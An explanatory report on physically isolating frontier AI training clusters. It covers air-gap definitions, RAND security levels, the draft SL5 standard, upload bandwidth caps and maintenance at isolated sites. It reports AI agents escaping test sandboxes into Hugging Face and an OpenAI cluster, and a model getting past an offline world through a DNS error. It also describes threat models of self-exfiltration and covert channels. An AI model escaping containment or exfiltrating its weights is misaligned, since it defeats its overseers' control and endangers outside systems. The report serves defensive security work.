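# Physically isolated computing clusters for frontier AI: cost, feasibility and the use of virtual sandboxes instead

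## What physical isolation means for an AI training cluster

A training cluster is thousands of AI chips joined by a fast internal network so that they can all work on one model at the same time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic use these clusters to develop frontier models, the most capable models of their day. A physically isolated, or air-gapped, cluster would have no network path to the outside world, so a person would have to carry anything that went in or out.

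Physical isolation became a public question in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and similar failures at other labs came to light. In October, an open letter asked labs to disconnect by default any models capable of cyberattacks and had 499 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). On 23 October, OpenAI described its move to offline training environments in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

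### What passes in and out of a cluster

Training produces weights, the numbers that a model has learned. In a 2025 talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on AI security, described them as massive matrices that mostly sit in data centres, though some labs still kept copies on researchers' laptops. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and running it costs far less than training it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites a training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (words or parts of words).

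Training a model requires bringing a lot of data and software into the cluster. Much of the training data comes from public websites or commercial suppliers. Researchers also send in code, which they change constantly and which relies on software packages from public repositories. The machines need updates too. The cluster sends out measurements of the run's progress, security logs, experimental results and, at the end, the weights.

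Nearly all of this is easier over a live connection, which is why clusters normally have one. Reinforcement learning, in which a model acts in a task setting and learns from the score it receives, adds to the need because many of the tasks involve web pages, applications and programming tools. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) relays an anonymous September 2026 post by an OpenAI security engineer, who wrote that training draws on many different resources and tools and that thousands of researchers build, alter and test the task settings.

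Selling a model creates another link to the outside, because customers use it over the internet and the servers that answer them need a copy of the weights. RAND exempts these production copies from the complete isolation it recommends for weights at its strictest security level. A lab that trained a model behind an air gap would still have to move the finished weights across the gap before offering the model to the public.

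### Air gaps, logical isolation and the steps between

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines two systems as air-gapped if they "are not connected physically" and "any logical connection is not automated", so that data crosses only by hand. Josefowitz (2022) quotes this wording in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, a message to a working group on network security, along with a colleague's proposal to add "or wirelessly". The addition makes sense because a cluster with a working radio link is not isolated, even if it has no cables. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* excludes both wired and wireless links and explains that people usually transfer data by copying it to a removable device, such as a USB drive, and carrying it to the other system.

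The condition about automation is easy to overlook. A weekly delivery of drives by courier doesn't break the air gap, but a scheduled job that moves files nightly through a storage device shared by two networks does, even if no ordinary network traffic can pass between them.

NIST also lists an older usage from a glossary for US national security systems. The entry for *logical perimeter* uses "air gap" for the place where an appropriate authority reliably reviews what leaves the system. This usage is stricter in one respect, because a courier carrying unexamined drives would meet the two conditions above but not the requirement for review. NIST warns readers against treating most entries in its *Glossary* as official or preferred definitions, so neither wording settles whether a given cluster counts as air-gapped.

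Logical isolation means that software or configuration separates equipment that remains physically connected. IBM's *What is an air gap?*, a vendor's guide, rates physical separation as the most secure and logical separation as more practical to keep up to date. Some vendors sell logical isolation as a "logical air gap", but the label alone is little guide to which network paths exist. NHIMG, an industry journal, notes that some teams apply it to any heavily segmented network, while others keep it for designs whose isolation can be proven under stated conditions.

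Several arrangements lie between an ordinary connection and a true air gap:

| Arrangement | What can still cross | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound traffic blocked by default | Inbound traffic, plus any exceptions in the rules | Firewall settings |
| Access through an approved proxy | Requests to a list of permitted destinations | A relay program and its list |
| One-way link | Data in a single direction | Hardware |
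| Air gap | Whatever a person carries | The absence of any link |

Blocking outbound traffic by default is the cheapest of these, but it depends entirely on the rules being complete. A proxy narrows the exceptions. For example, a machine inside can request a software package from one approved repository through the proxy, and it has no other route out. But the proxy is itself a program with connections on both sides, and an attacker who takes control of it can use both. Security engineers try to limit the damage by layering controls. OpenAI explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that, after the Hugging Face break-in, it set out to arrange its network so that the compromise of one workload or supporting service would not by itself open a way to the internet. This is still logical isolation, but more than one control has to fail before a machine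 inside can reach the internet.

A one-way link uses a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction, so no change of settings can reverse it. The link does not meet NIST's definition of an air gap because it is a physical and automatic connection, but some regulators accept it for the same purpose. The US nuclear regulator requires either a data diode or an air gap between reactor safety systems and outside communications, according to a conference speech by the cybersecurity entrepreneur Erik Vaughan, summarised in Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty*.

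The direction of the diode determines which threats it protects an AI cluster against. An inward-pointing diode would let a lab feed in data and software while letting nothing out by that route, which protects the weights but leaves the cluster open to poisoned data. An outward-pointing diode would let monitoring logs reach a control room and would block commands from outside, but it could also be used to smuggle out weights unless something limited what it could carry.

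### Weights, the research network and the machines that run code

People who call for an AI lab to be "disconnected" may mean quite different parts of it. The smallest part is the weights. A lab can keep them on a few machines, restrict access to those machines, and leave the rest of its network unchanged. According to RAND, frontier weights are terabytes in size, and copying a single terabyte at one megabyte per second takes more than eleven days. A hardware cap on the outgoing data rate could therefore make theft over the network very slow. Some experts RAND interviewed thought such caps extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

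Research know-how lacks the bulk that helps protect model weights. Thiergart points out that an algorithmic secret may be a couple of lines of code. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) finds such knowledge spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and some of it can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A lab that wants to protect its methods as well as its weights has to isolate the whole research network, including the places where researchers sit, and even then employees can carry knowledge out in their heads. This wider air gap surrounds a network, which can extend beyond one building. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), for instance, allows encrypted links between distant sites inside the gap and puts the weights in a more tightly closed enclave within it.

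The remaining target is the set of machines on which AI agents run code. An agent is a language model that acts through software tools. Its weights normally sit on an inference server, the machine that computes the model's outputs. A control program sends the inference server a task and receives text in reply. If the text contains a command, the control program passes it to an execution server, usually a separate machine, which runs the command and returns the result as text. The control program adds the result to the record of the task and requests the next step from the model. This loop may repeat hundreds of times.

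The execution server does not need a copy of the weights. Labs usually run the agent's code there inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where a program can run without reaching other systems. One way to build a sandbox is with virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share physical hardware.

An agent can leave its sandbox while its weights stay in the lab. Its commands then take effect on machines that nobody meant it to touch, but each new step still requires a call to the inference server, so the lab can stop the agent by refusing those calls. OpenAI relied on this after the July incident, when it temporarily stopped frontier-model inference on its research clusters for any run that could execute code or had tools with a route to the internet.

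This protection has two weak points. First, an agent with valid login credentials could run its control program on an outside machine and keep calling the lab's inference server, if that server accepts outside calls. Second, an agent that gets from the execution server into the rest of the lab's network could try to reach the inference server as any other intruder would. This possibility is worth taking seriously because, in Vaughan's account, the July agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own computing clusters.

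In October, OpenAI removed live internet access from all frontier models in training, according to a company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents, OpenAI Is Now Training Its* (2026). The models instead use what OpenAI calls an offline world, a stored copy of parts of the web in which they can browse, search and use applications. This is a serious restriction, but it is not an air gap. On 20 September, a model had already found a way outside the offline world through a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and such a mistake can open a path only where a physical connection exists.

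### Theft from outside, escape from inside

Two dangers drive the interest in isolation. The first is that an outsider steals the weights. The thief gets an expensive product without paying for it and, as Thiergart stresses, can remove the model's safety training. The second is that the model reaches systems outside the lab, either because it pursues an assigned task by forbidden means or because its goals differ from those of its developers. Thiergart wants labs to treat their models as a new type of insider threat. She does not think any containment could hold a superintelligent system indefinitely, but she values containment for the extra time it would give.

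Isolating the weights protects against theft. It does not protect an outside company from an agent that attacks its servers, because the agent needs only an execution server with a working connection. Isolating the execution servers addresses such attacks but not theft, since a foreign intelligence service can bribe an employee who has access to the weights and does not need to go through a sandbox.

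The dangers of weight theft and of a model escaping its developer's control overlap when a model steals its own weights. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, he describes an AI system that finds a way to run on hardware outside its developer's control, where the developer can no longer switch it off. To do this with its own weights, a model would have to get them out of the lab, so the barriers that stop a human thief would also hinder the model.

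The main argument for an air gap around the whole research network is that it addresses both dangers at once, though it eliminates neither. RAND lists 38 methods of attack on model weights, including digital access to air-gapped networks, portable devices planted on the premises, and bribery of staff. An isolated network also has to take in data and software from outside, and these can carry an attack.

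RAND's report also sets out the five security levels that most discussion of AI security now relies on. Each level is defined by the attackers a system could probably withstand. Level 1 covers amateurs, and level 2 covers professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort. Level 3 covers criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, and level 4 covers most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups. At level 5, a lab could plausibly claim to thwart most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND calls for a completely isolated network for weights only at level 5.

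In 2024, RAND judged that level 5 was not yet attainable and that labs would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated, based on her contact with the companies, that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. RAND's interviewees largely agreed about levels 1 and 2, but their views on the higher levels ranged from the belief that level 3 measures would stop every attacker to the belief that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

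RAND limited the scale to resistance to the theft of weights, so a high level is not direct evidence that a lab can keep an agent away from other people's computers. The draft SL5 standard does include misaligned models among its threats and says many of the same defences should work against them, but it leaves measures specific to misaligned models for a later version.

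## How an air-gapped training cluster is built

There is no agreed standard for building an air-gapped AI cluster. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft published by NIST, found a lack of established standards, guidelines and best practices for AI data centre security in general. The draft SL5 Standard is an attempt to write such a standard for labs that want the highest of RAND's five security levels, and it is specific enough to follow from the outer fence to the chips.

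Thiergart and colleagues released it in March 2026 as version 0.1, a preliminary draft that they expect to refine significantly. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that Thiergart leads with Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology. About 100 people work on the technical side of the task force, including security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data centre operators. In the acknowledgements, they thank OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO, but note that being listed does not imply agreement with the whole document.

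The draft covers only what a lab has to start years in advance, such as buildings, chips and vetting programmes. The task force wants labs to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. A lab can't put up a shielded building or design a chip in six months, so those have to exist already.

Some of the requirements are extreme because the draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge, with several years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. The draft's main use case is a lab close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that a frontier model at that stage is worth more for the research it does inside the lab than for customer revenue, so they can propose a network that no customer can reach.

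### The building

The building rules come from ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive on rooms for its most sensitive classified information. They divide space into Red Zones, where people and machines may store or process protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to that information but can be in the same building.

An intruder would first meet perimeter fencing, then access controls on the building, then controlled areas around the Red Zone. These layers give guards more chances to notice someone before they reach anything valuable. The Red Zone is a closed box whose walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier with enough soundproofing to prevent eavesdropping. It has no windows unless a safety code requires them, and any such window must stay shut and block radio and light signals. Pipes and ducts for power, cooling and fire suppression have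 to pass through the barrier without leaving a gap. This is much more work for a training cluster than for a conference room, because the chips need so much power and cooling. The draft does not yet settle how to separate these services where several Red Zones share them.

People enter and leave only through vestibules with two sets of interlocking doors, an identity check, and sensors that detect a second person following the first. Sensors also cover every entry point and detect movement inside. When an alarm goes off, guards have five minutes to respond if protected material is in the open and fifteen if it is locked in approved containers. A hall of running servers would presumably fall under the five-minute rule.

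The next layer deals with signals that escape without any network connection. Electronic equipment gives off faint radio emissions and draws power in patterns that depend on what it is computing, and a well-equipped attacker can extract information from both. The US government calls its countermeasures TEMPEST. In the draft, they consist of radio shielding around the Red Zone and dedicated power equipment that hides the patterns on the supply line. All equipment must be wired, with any wireless parts disabled or removed, and cameras, microphones and videoconferencing devices are forbidden.

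Machines that handle protected weights also need shielded racks, which must weaken emissions between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. Thiergart and colleagues justify this second layer of shielding by the familiar risk of foreign spies and the more unusual risk that an advanced model might vary its own hardware's emissions to send messages out. They have not settled whether every rack needs the full 100 decibels.

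A lab worried only about stolen weights and encryption keys can apply less of ICD 705 than one that also fears sabotage, uncontrolled models or the theft of research methods. RAND likewise finds that protecting research methods from the most capable states could require isolated facilities.

Inspection may be the weakest part of the building rules. The draft lets the lab's own chief security officer or site manager certify the building, whereas a classified facility would need government accreditation. The draft raises the question of whether private self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

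### One network across several sites

The lab develops, trains and internally uses its protected models on the SL5 Network, which runs inside the Red Zones. The network has no connection to any outside network and no public-facing components. The lab sets its own capability thresholds for which models need this protection, and it can serve weaker models to customers from ordinary data centres.

The isolation has to include the network that administrators use to manage the hardware. Guo and Tomlinson describe the baseboard management controller, a small processor on each server's motherboard that lets administrators monitor, restart and update the machine remotely. It works independently of the server's operating system and usually has its own network. If a lab disconnected its main network but left this one connected, the cluster would not be air-gapped, and an intruder who got in that way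 would have deep control over the servers.

The SL5 Network can span several sites. Researchers in a San Francisco office, for example, could work on a cluster in another state if the office meets the same building rules. Encryptors at the edge of each site encrypt everything that leaves and decrypt everything that arrives. The draft requires two in series at each connection, so that traffic is encrypted twice. They must come from different suppliers, so that if one has a flaw in its firmware or key handling, the other still protects the content. The US National Security Agency calls this approach the "Rule of Two".

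Both devices must meet at least Level 3 of the four levels in the US federal standard for cryptographic hardware. The government has stronger, NSA-certified encryptors, but a private lab could get them only with government cooperation. The design also does not yet specify how to provide backup for encryptors that cut the connection when they fail. Cutting the connection is the safe way to fail, but it stops work at both sites.

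The term "air-gapped" fits less well when a cluster uses these long-distance links. Guo and Tomlinson point out that joining data centres exposes internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers can intercept traffic or insert themselves between the two ends. The cluster therefore has a physical path to outside equipment and relies on encryption to keep outsiders from using it. A cluster with all its machines and researchers at one site would not depend on encryption in this way.

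### Weight enclaves and the single-site rule

Inside the SL5 Network, a weight enclave further isolates the model weights. It contains only the systems that need direct access to protected weights, which are those used to train, run and fine-tune the models and to examine their internal workings. Only software that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed may run there.

Thiergart and colleagues call the enclaves air-gapped subnetworks, but they use the term more loosely than NIST defines it. New code enters an enclave and the model's answers leave it over a managed connection, so nobody has to carry a drive. The enclave is better described as having one narrow, guarded connection to the rest of the SL5 Network, which itself has no connection to the internet.

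Each enclave must fit inside a single facility. A lab may have several enclaves at different facilities, but no network may connect them directly. Data too large for an enclave's outgoing connection must travel on encrypted physical media. Enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, even to a neighbouring building, must run through hardened, alarmed conduits whether or not it is encrypted.

The rule exists because of what training chips send each other. During training, groups of chips process different batches of data and calculate gradients, which indicate how each weight should change. The groups must combine their gradients before taking the next step. A full set of gradients has one number for every weight, so it is roughly as large as the model. Any link fast enough to combine gradients between two sites would also be fast enough to carry the weights away.

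The draft standard would prevent a lab from training a protected model across several data centres, a method labs use to train larger models. Guo and Tomlinson explain that this method gets around the limits on space, power and cooling at any one site. They give the example of Microsoft, which connects distant sites with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can work on the same model in near real time. Under the standard, a lab's largest ordinary training run of such a model would be limited by what one facility can power and cool.

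Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that distributed training may be infeasible under their rule, or may need very different methods. As a speculative example, they suggest that several sites could do reinforcement learning separately and exchange gradients once a day on physical media. Reinforcement learning suits this arrangement better than most training does, because much of the computing goes into attempting tasks, which each site can do on its own. For a model with a terabyte of weights, one delivery a day would match an average network speed of about 93 megabits per second, which is slow by data centre standards. Each site would also spend the day working from weights that lacked the other sites' latest updates.

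The rule could still change, because one of the draft's three main open questions is whether any long-distance connection can withstand a state attacker, even with several approved encryptors in series. The draft requests both security analysis and ideas for training methods that could work with data carried by courier.

### The cap on outgoing data

Hardware limits the speed of an enclave's outgoing connection. Software cannot raise the limit, so it would still hold if an intruder, or the model itself, took over every computer inside. Thiergart and colleagues treat the limit as the last line of defence, meant to prevent theft even if nobody notices the attempt.

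Before the draft, Ryan Greenblatt described the idea in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, suggesting that a strict enough limit might keep the weights in while still letting the model's text out. Rinberg, who has worked on the problem with Keri Warr of Anthropic, writes that Anthropic has adopted upload limits for this purpose.

The time needed to copy the weights out is

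t = S / B

where S is the size of the weights in bits and B is the speed of the link in bits per second. Take a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. It occupies a trillion bytes, or eight trillion bits. At 1 megabit per second, copying it takes eight million seconds, or about 93 days. At 1 gigabit per second, it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

The slower link, at one megabit (125,000 bytes) per second, can still carry a full-length novel every four or five seconds. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so the link can carry about 31,000 tokens per second.

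| Speed of outgoing link | Time to copy 1 terabyte of weights | Time if compressed 16-fold | Plain text the link can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 5.8 days | 31,000 tokens per second |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 14 hours | 310,000 tokens per second |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.1 million tokens per second |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | 31 million tokens per second |

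A thief who used the whole link would interrupt the lab's work and probably get caught. One who used only a tenth of the 1-megabit link, hidden among ordinary traffic, would need about two and a half years. But a thief with access to several enclaves that hold the same model could copy a different part of the weights from each. Using the full 1-megabit link of each of ten enclaves, the thief could copy the model in about nine days, so a lab has to set its limits based on the combined speed of all its enclaves. The draft does not propose a specific speed.

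Whether the lab can work within a low limit depends on how much text the model produces and how the lab packages it. nacicankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that a group of 256 Nvidia chips would produce about 385,000 tokens per second, based on figures that the Chinese lab DeepSeek published for its own models. Sending that output as plain text takes about 12 megabits per second. But when a model sends its answer to a customer token by token, each token usually comes with about 250 bytes of labels and formatting, which raises the requirement to 0.77 gigabits per second. At that speed, the trillion-parameter model could be copied out in under three hours.

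A large commercial data centre is a poor candidate for a single bandwidth cap at its outer edge. nacicankaya estimates that customer requests to a data centre with 200,000 chips generate about 600 gigabits of traffic per second, enough to carry a terabyte of weights in 13 seconds. The cap makes more sense for a lab's internal research, where the lab can choose what crosses the boundary. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combining results before they leave, and placing systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave. They also suggest having the protected model send out only high-level plans for experiments, which weaker models outside can carry out.

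The calculation assumes that the thief moves the whole file at its original size. Brown and Mazeika, in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, found that attackers could shrink language models by up to 16 times with little loss in quality by designing the compression for theft. This would cut the 93 days to less than six. A 16-fold reduction is a worst case here, because weights stored at one byte each leave less room for compression than weights stored at two. Small models are also easier to steal. One with seven billion parameters would cross the 1-megabit link uncompressed in under 16 hours.

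A bandwidth cap is almost useless for protecting small but valuable outputs. A 10-kilobyte file describing a new training method would cross the 1-megabit link in less than a tenth of a second. Even the model's ordinary answers can be valuable, because a competitor who collects enough of them can train a cheaper model to imitate the original. The draft counts outputs and research secrets among the assets to protect, and says a lab needs other controls wherever the model is not much larger than the data that has to leave the cluster.

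Information can also leave through hidden channels, such as small variations in message timing or unused header fields. A device on the outgoing link can rewrite the headers and even out the timing. By nacicankaya's rough estimate, about 100 bits per second might still get through, though nobody has yet tested this figure on real data centre traffic. At that rate, the terabyte of weights would take about 2,500 years to leak, but the 10-kilobyte file would take about 13 minutes.

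### Sandboxes inside the air gap

An air-gapped cluster still needs sandboxes. Thiergart and colleagues expect protected models to write and run their own research experiments, and require these to run in confined physical or virtual machines with limited privileges. These machines belong to the wider SL5 Network and must be outside the weight enclaves.

The enclave boundary therefore falls between the inference server and the execution servers, and the model's commands cross it through the capped link. If each agent wrote 50 tokens per second, a link capped at 1 megabit per second could carry the plain-text output of about 600 agents at once. The commands' results can be much larger, but they travel inwards, so the outbound cap does not apply to them.

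An agent that broke out of its sandbox on an air-gapped network could not attack another company over the internet, but it could still reach other machines on the lab's network. There it might alter experiments, read research code or interfere with the systems that monitor it. Vaughan described the takeover of an internal cluster at OpenAI, which an air gap alone would not have prevented.

The draft gives little detail on how strong the confined machines must be. Guo and Tomlinson warn that software can escape from containers and virtual machines into the host computer or adjacent memory, and mention weaknesses in the software that separates virtual machines. Running the riskiest experiments on separate physical machines would avoid most of these problems, but each machine would still need a network connection to receive commands.

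### Parts that labs cannot yet buy

Much of this design relies on things that already exist. Governments have long built rooms to the ICD 705 standard, companies sell network encryptors, and hardware for inspecting all traffic at a site's edge is available. nacicankaya points to devices that the German stock exchange uses to record every message with a precise timestamp, and to a German network card approved for secret-level government traffic. The technology behind both is in everyday use, but a lab would have to adapt either device before using it to cap an enclave's bandwidth.

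The main gap is in the AI chips. An ordinary chip trusts the host computer that it is plugged into, so an attacker who controls the host may be able to read the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want a chip that can protect the weights even from its own host and from someone with physical access to it. It would need:

- a protected circuit holding a unique identity and secret keys, so that the chip can prove what it is and which firmware it runs
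- control over its own memory, so that the host cannot read the weights even with full administrator rights
- encryption of all data that travels between chips
- protection against physical tampering wherever the weights exist in unencrypted form, possibly including automatic erasure
- a check that the lab has approved each program before it runs

Commercial chips offer some of this as confidential computing, hardware features that protect data while a computer is using it. Even Nvidia's Blackwell chips had gaps in this protection as of March 2026, according to the draft. They did not control their own memory protection and code checks, which depended on a secure area of the host's processor. Commercial suppliers also excluded physical attacks from the threats they promised to resist. If a lab runs its weights on several kinds of chip, the weights are only as safe as the least secure one.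 Google's AI chips did not yet support confidential computing, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a personal newsletter.

Another missing feature would stop an attacker from combining approved operations, which might each be harmless alone, into a sequence that could copy out the weights. The chip could check that operations run in an approved order, as researchers demonstrated in a 2024 design called Ascend-CC. Alternatively, a lab could merge many operations into one large program and verify that it leaks nothing. This wouldn't require the chip manufacturer's help, but it would make the software more complicated. It is uncertain whether either approach can handle the full range of work in an enclave.

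The draft gives the lead time for new chip features only as "years". Designers have to include these features before the final design goes to the factory, so a lab must ask for them while the manufacturer is still planning the chip. When the chips arrive, the lab should test a sample to confirm the protections work. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether suitable chips will be ready for the 2028 or 2029 target. A lab could meet the building and network requirements by then and still have to run its most valuable model on chips that fall short of the standard.

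### RAND's design for finished models

RAND is more optimistic about a facility that only runs trained models. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a level 5 facility of this kind, says it could be built today with proven technologies, and recommends that interested organisations start on detailed designs and prototypes.

The design splits the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which are one-way links. Ordinary network software requires the receiving machine to confirm that data has arrived. A diode blocks that reply, so the parts need special rules for exchanging data. RAND wants engineers to verify those rules formally, by proving mathematically that they behave as specified. Such proofs are practical only for simple systems, so the design leaves out every feature the facility does not need, down to the circuits.

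The facility can be this simple because it runs a finished model. The weights don't change, and the software can be fixed in advance, which is not practical during training. Fixed software and few connections also give an attacker fewer ways to take over the host computers, so the facility may depend less on chips with built-in defenses.

The design limits the facility's connectivity, restricts physical access, and prevents operators from freely updating the software. RAND accepts that these constraints rule out general use and recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A lab could use such a site to run a finished model for a government, but it would still need something like the SL5 Network to develop its next model.

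*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) makes similar choices to protect an AI data centre from a state attacker. Comer and Young listed every step the facility had to perform, removed as many steps and features as they could, and defined the limits that each remaining part had to obey. They came to think of the data centre as a factory with a fixed process, and concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited benefits. Their design has no networking, accepts delays and interruptions in service, restricts what physical materials can enter, and keeps the number of people on site to a minimum.

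## Staffing and repair inside an isolated site

Even a site designed to need few people will need technicians, because the hardware in a large training cluster fails several times a day. An air gap has little effect on the software that restarts a run after a failure, which works inside the cluster. It does make it harder to find the broken part, replace it and dispose of it.

### What breaks, and how often

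In 2024, Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs, the processors that do most of the computing in AI training. Over 54 days the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta's engineers attributed about 78% of these interruptions to hardware. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports about the same share for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs.

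| Cause of interruption | Llama 3, 16,000 GPUs | Later run, 32,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 50 |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 | 155 |
| Devices on the server's internal PCIe links | not listed | 122 |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 36 |
| Storage drives | 3 | 30 |
| Silent data corruption | 6 | 37 |
| Cooling, thermal contact and heat sensors | 6 | 3 |
| Software bugs | 54 | 48 |
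| All causes, including others | 419 | 678 |

Between the two runs, faulty GPUs fell from the most common cause to the fourth, after Meta's engineers fixed particular failure modes and became quicker to exclude faulty chips. Memory became the most common cause. By contrast, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) found that memory on Delta, a university supercomputer with 1,168 GPUs, went over 30 times longer between errors than the rest of the GPU hardware. Delta's results come mainly from an older generation of chips. A lab that has to stock spare parts for a closed site in advance therefore can't rely on another operator's record, and its own may be a poor guide once it buys new chips.

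Optics and cooling cause fewer stoppages. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reproduces figures for clusters run by the Chinese company ByteDance, where network cards account for 5.7% of faults and optical cables for 0.9%. But cooling and power still create maintenance work. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) reports that 13% of the maintenance tickets from a ByteDance cluster concerned the building or its environment, 41% the hardware and 46% the software.

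Each part is fairly reliable, but a cluster has a great many of them. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for GPUs, cites an estimate that if network links last five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs with one link each would have its first link failure within half an hour. Five years is about 44,000 hours, and dividing that by 100,000 links gives about 26 minutes.

Because the GPUs must combine their results at every step, one failure can stop all of them. The run then returns to its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and other data needed to resume training, and repeats the work done since. For 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues estimate a failure every 18 minutes and a restart time of up to 10 minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for training. They raised that share to 80% by dividing the GPUs into groups that each hold a full copy of the model, so only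 the group with the broken server has to stop.

A part that slows down can do as much damage as one that stops. On Vela, an IBM training cluster, a faulty power card in one server made a job on 96 servers run almost three times slower, according to *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024). The hardest faults to find are in chips that keep running but produce wrong results. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions of this kind to seven servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a similar case in which engineers needed more than eight hours of stress testing to identify the faulty machines. An isolated site needs people who can diagnose such faults as well as people who can swap parts.

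### The ordinary repair process

At a site with normal connections, a repair goes roughly like this:

1. Monitoring software notices the fault. Nvidia's driver reports numbered error codes, and operators also watch temperatures, memory errors and network speeds.
2. The scheduling software takes the server out of use and restarts the job on a spare. The 63-server cluster in Lablup's report had three spares, while IBM kept about 10% of Vela in reserve.
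3. Software or an administrator tries a reset or reboot. Vela's most common fault was a slowdown in the links inside a server, and a reset fixed it at least 95% of the time.
4. If the fault persists, the server runs diagnostic tests. *HardwareDx* (2026) describes a system that uses the results to choose a repair, for machines with over 100 replaceable parts.
5. A technician carries out the repair, and the tests run again. In shared data centres the technician is often a local contractor. After too many failed attempts, the case goes to an expert.
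6. The supplier repairs or replaces major parts. IBM's own staff changed memory modules, but the supplier dealt with most failed GPU boards.

Automation handles the early steps so well that the Llama 3 run needed significant manual intervention only three times in 54 days. Technicians still had to deal with the broken hardware, but could do so while the run continued on other machines.

Spare servers make this possible. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) reports that top cloud providers with experience of clusters of more than 4,000 GPUs keep 2–6% of their servers ready as replacements. Weaker providers tend to have no guaranteed spares and rely on the server manufacturer for repairs, so a job may wait hours or days.

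Other companies also help with diagnosis over the network. Five organisations, including Nvidia's Korean branch and the storage supplier VAST Data, shared monitoring data from the cluster that Lablup studied. Together they diagnosed a storage bottleneck that appeared with 60 servers but not in tests with two to four. Lablup claims that no single team could have isolated the problem. Lablup was one of the five, so it has an interest in the arrangement looking good, but a storage fault at that scale plausibly did need the storage supplier's engineers.

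### What the air gap changes

The first three steps can continue much as before, because the monitoring, the spare servers and the controls for resetting them are all inside the cluster. Diagnosis is the first step to change, because an on-call engineer can no longer log in from home. Under the draft SL5 Standard, she could work from any Red Zone office on the same isolated network, but a cluster without links to other sites needs its experts on the premises. A technician also can't use a phone to show a supplier's engineer an odd fault, because the draft bans cameras and wireless devices from the Red Zone.

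The rules are even stricter inside a weight enclave. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit interactive coding there, so an engineer would have to get even a ten-line diagnostic script tested and signed before running it. A sensible lab would prepare a large collection of signed diagnostic tools before the enclave opens.

Suppliers would stop receiving live data from the machines. The lab could send them logs on a drive, but somebody would have to check that the logs contained no secrets. Alternatively, the lab could bring the suppliers' engineers inside or learn to do without them. If it did without them, it would need very good monitoring of its own. Even on Delta, which was not isolated, a memory error persisted for 17 days because no monitoring alert prompted staff to reset the GPU.

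Staff would have to carry in new firmware, the low-level software built into chips and drives. During the 32,000-GPU run, a firmware bug switched some storage drives into a read-only mode. Staff at an isolated site with the same drives would have to learn of the fix from outside, bring it in, test it and install it across the cluster. The lab would depend on the manufacturer for every firmware fix to its AI chips, because the draft requires the chips to reject any firmware that the manufacturer has not signed. This rule stops an intruder from using altered firmware to turn off a chip's other defences.

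Replacement parts need to be checked for counterfeits and signs of tampering. The draft calls for physically inspecting critical hardware before first use, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. Inspecting each part only when a server needs it would delay repairs, so a lab would do better to inspect parts in bulk and store them inside the Red Zone.

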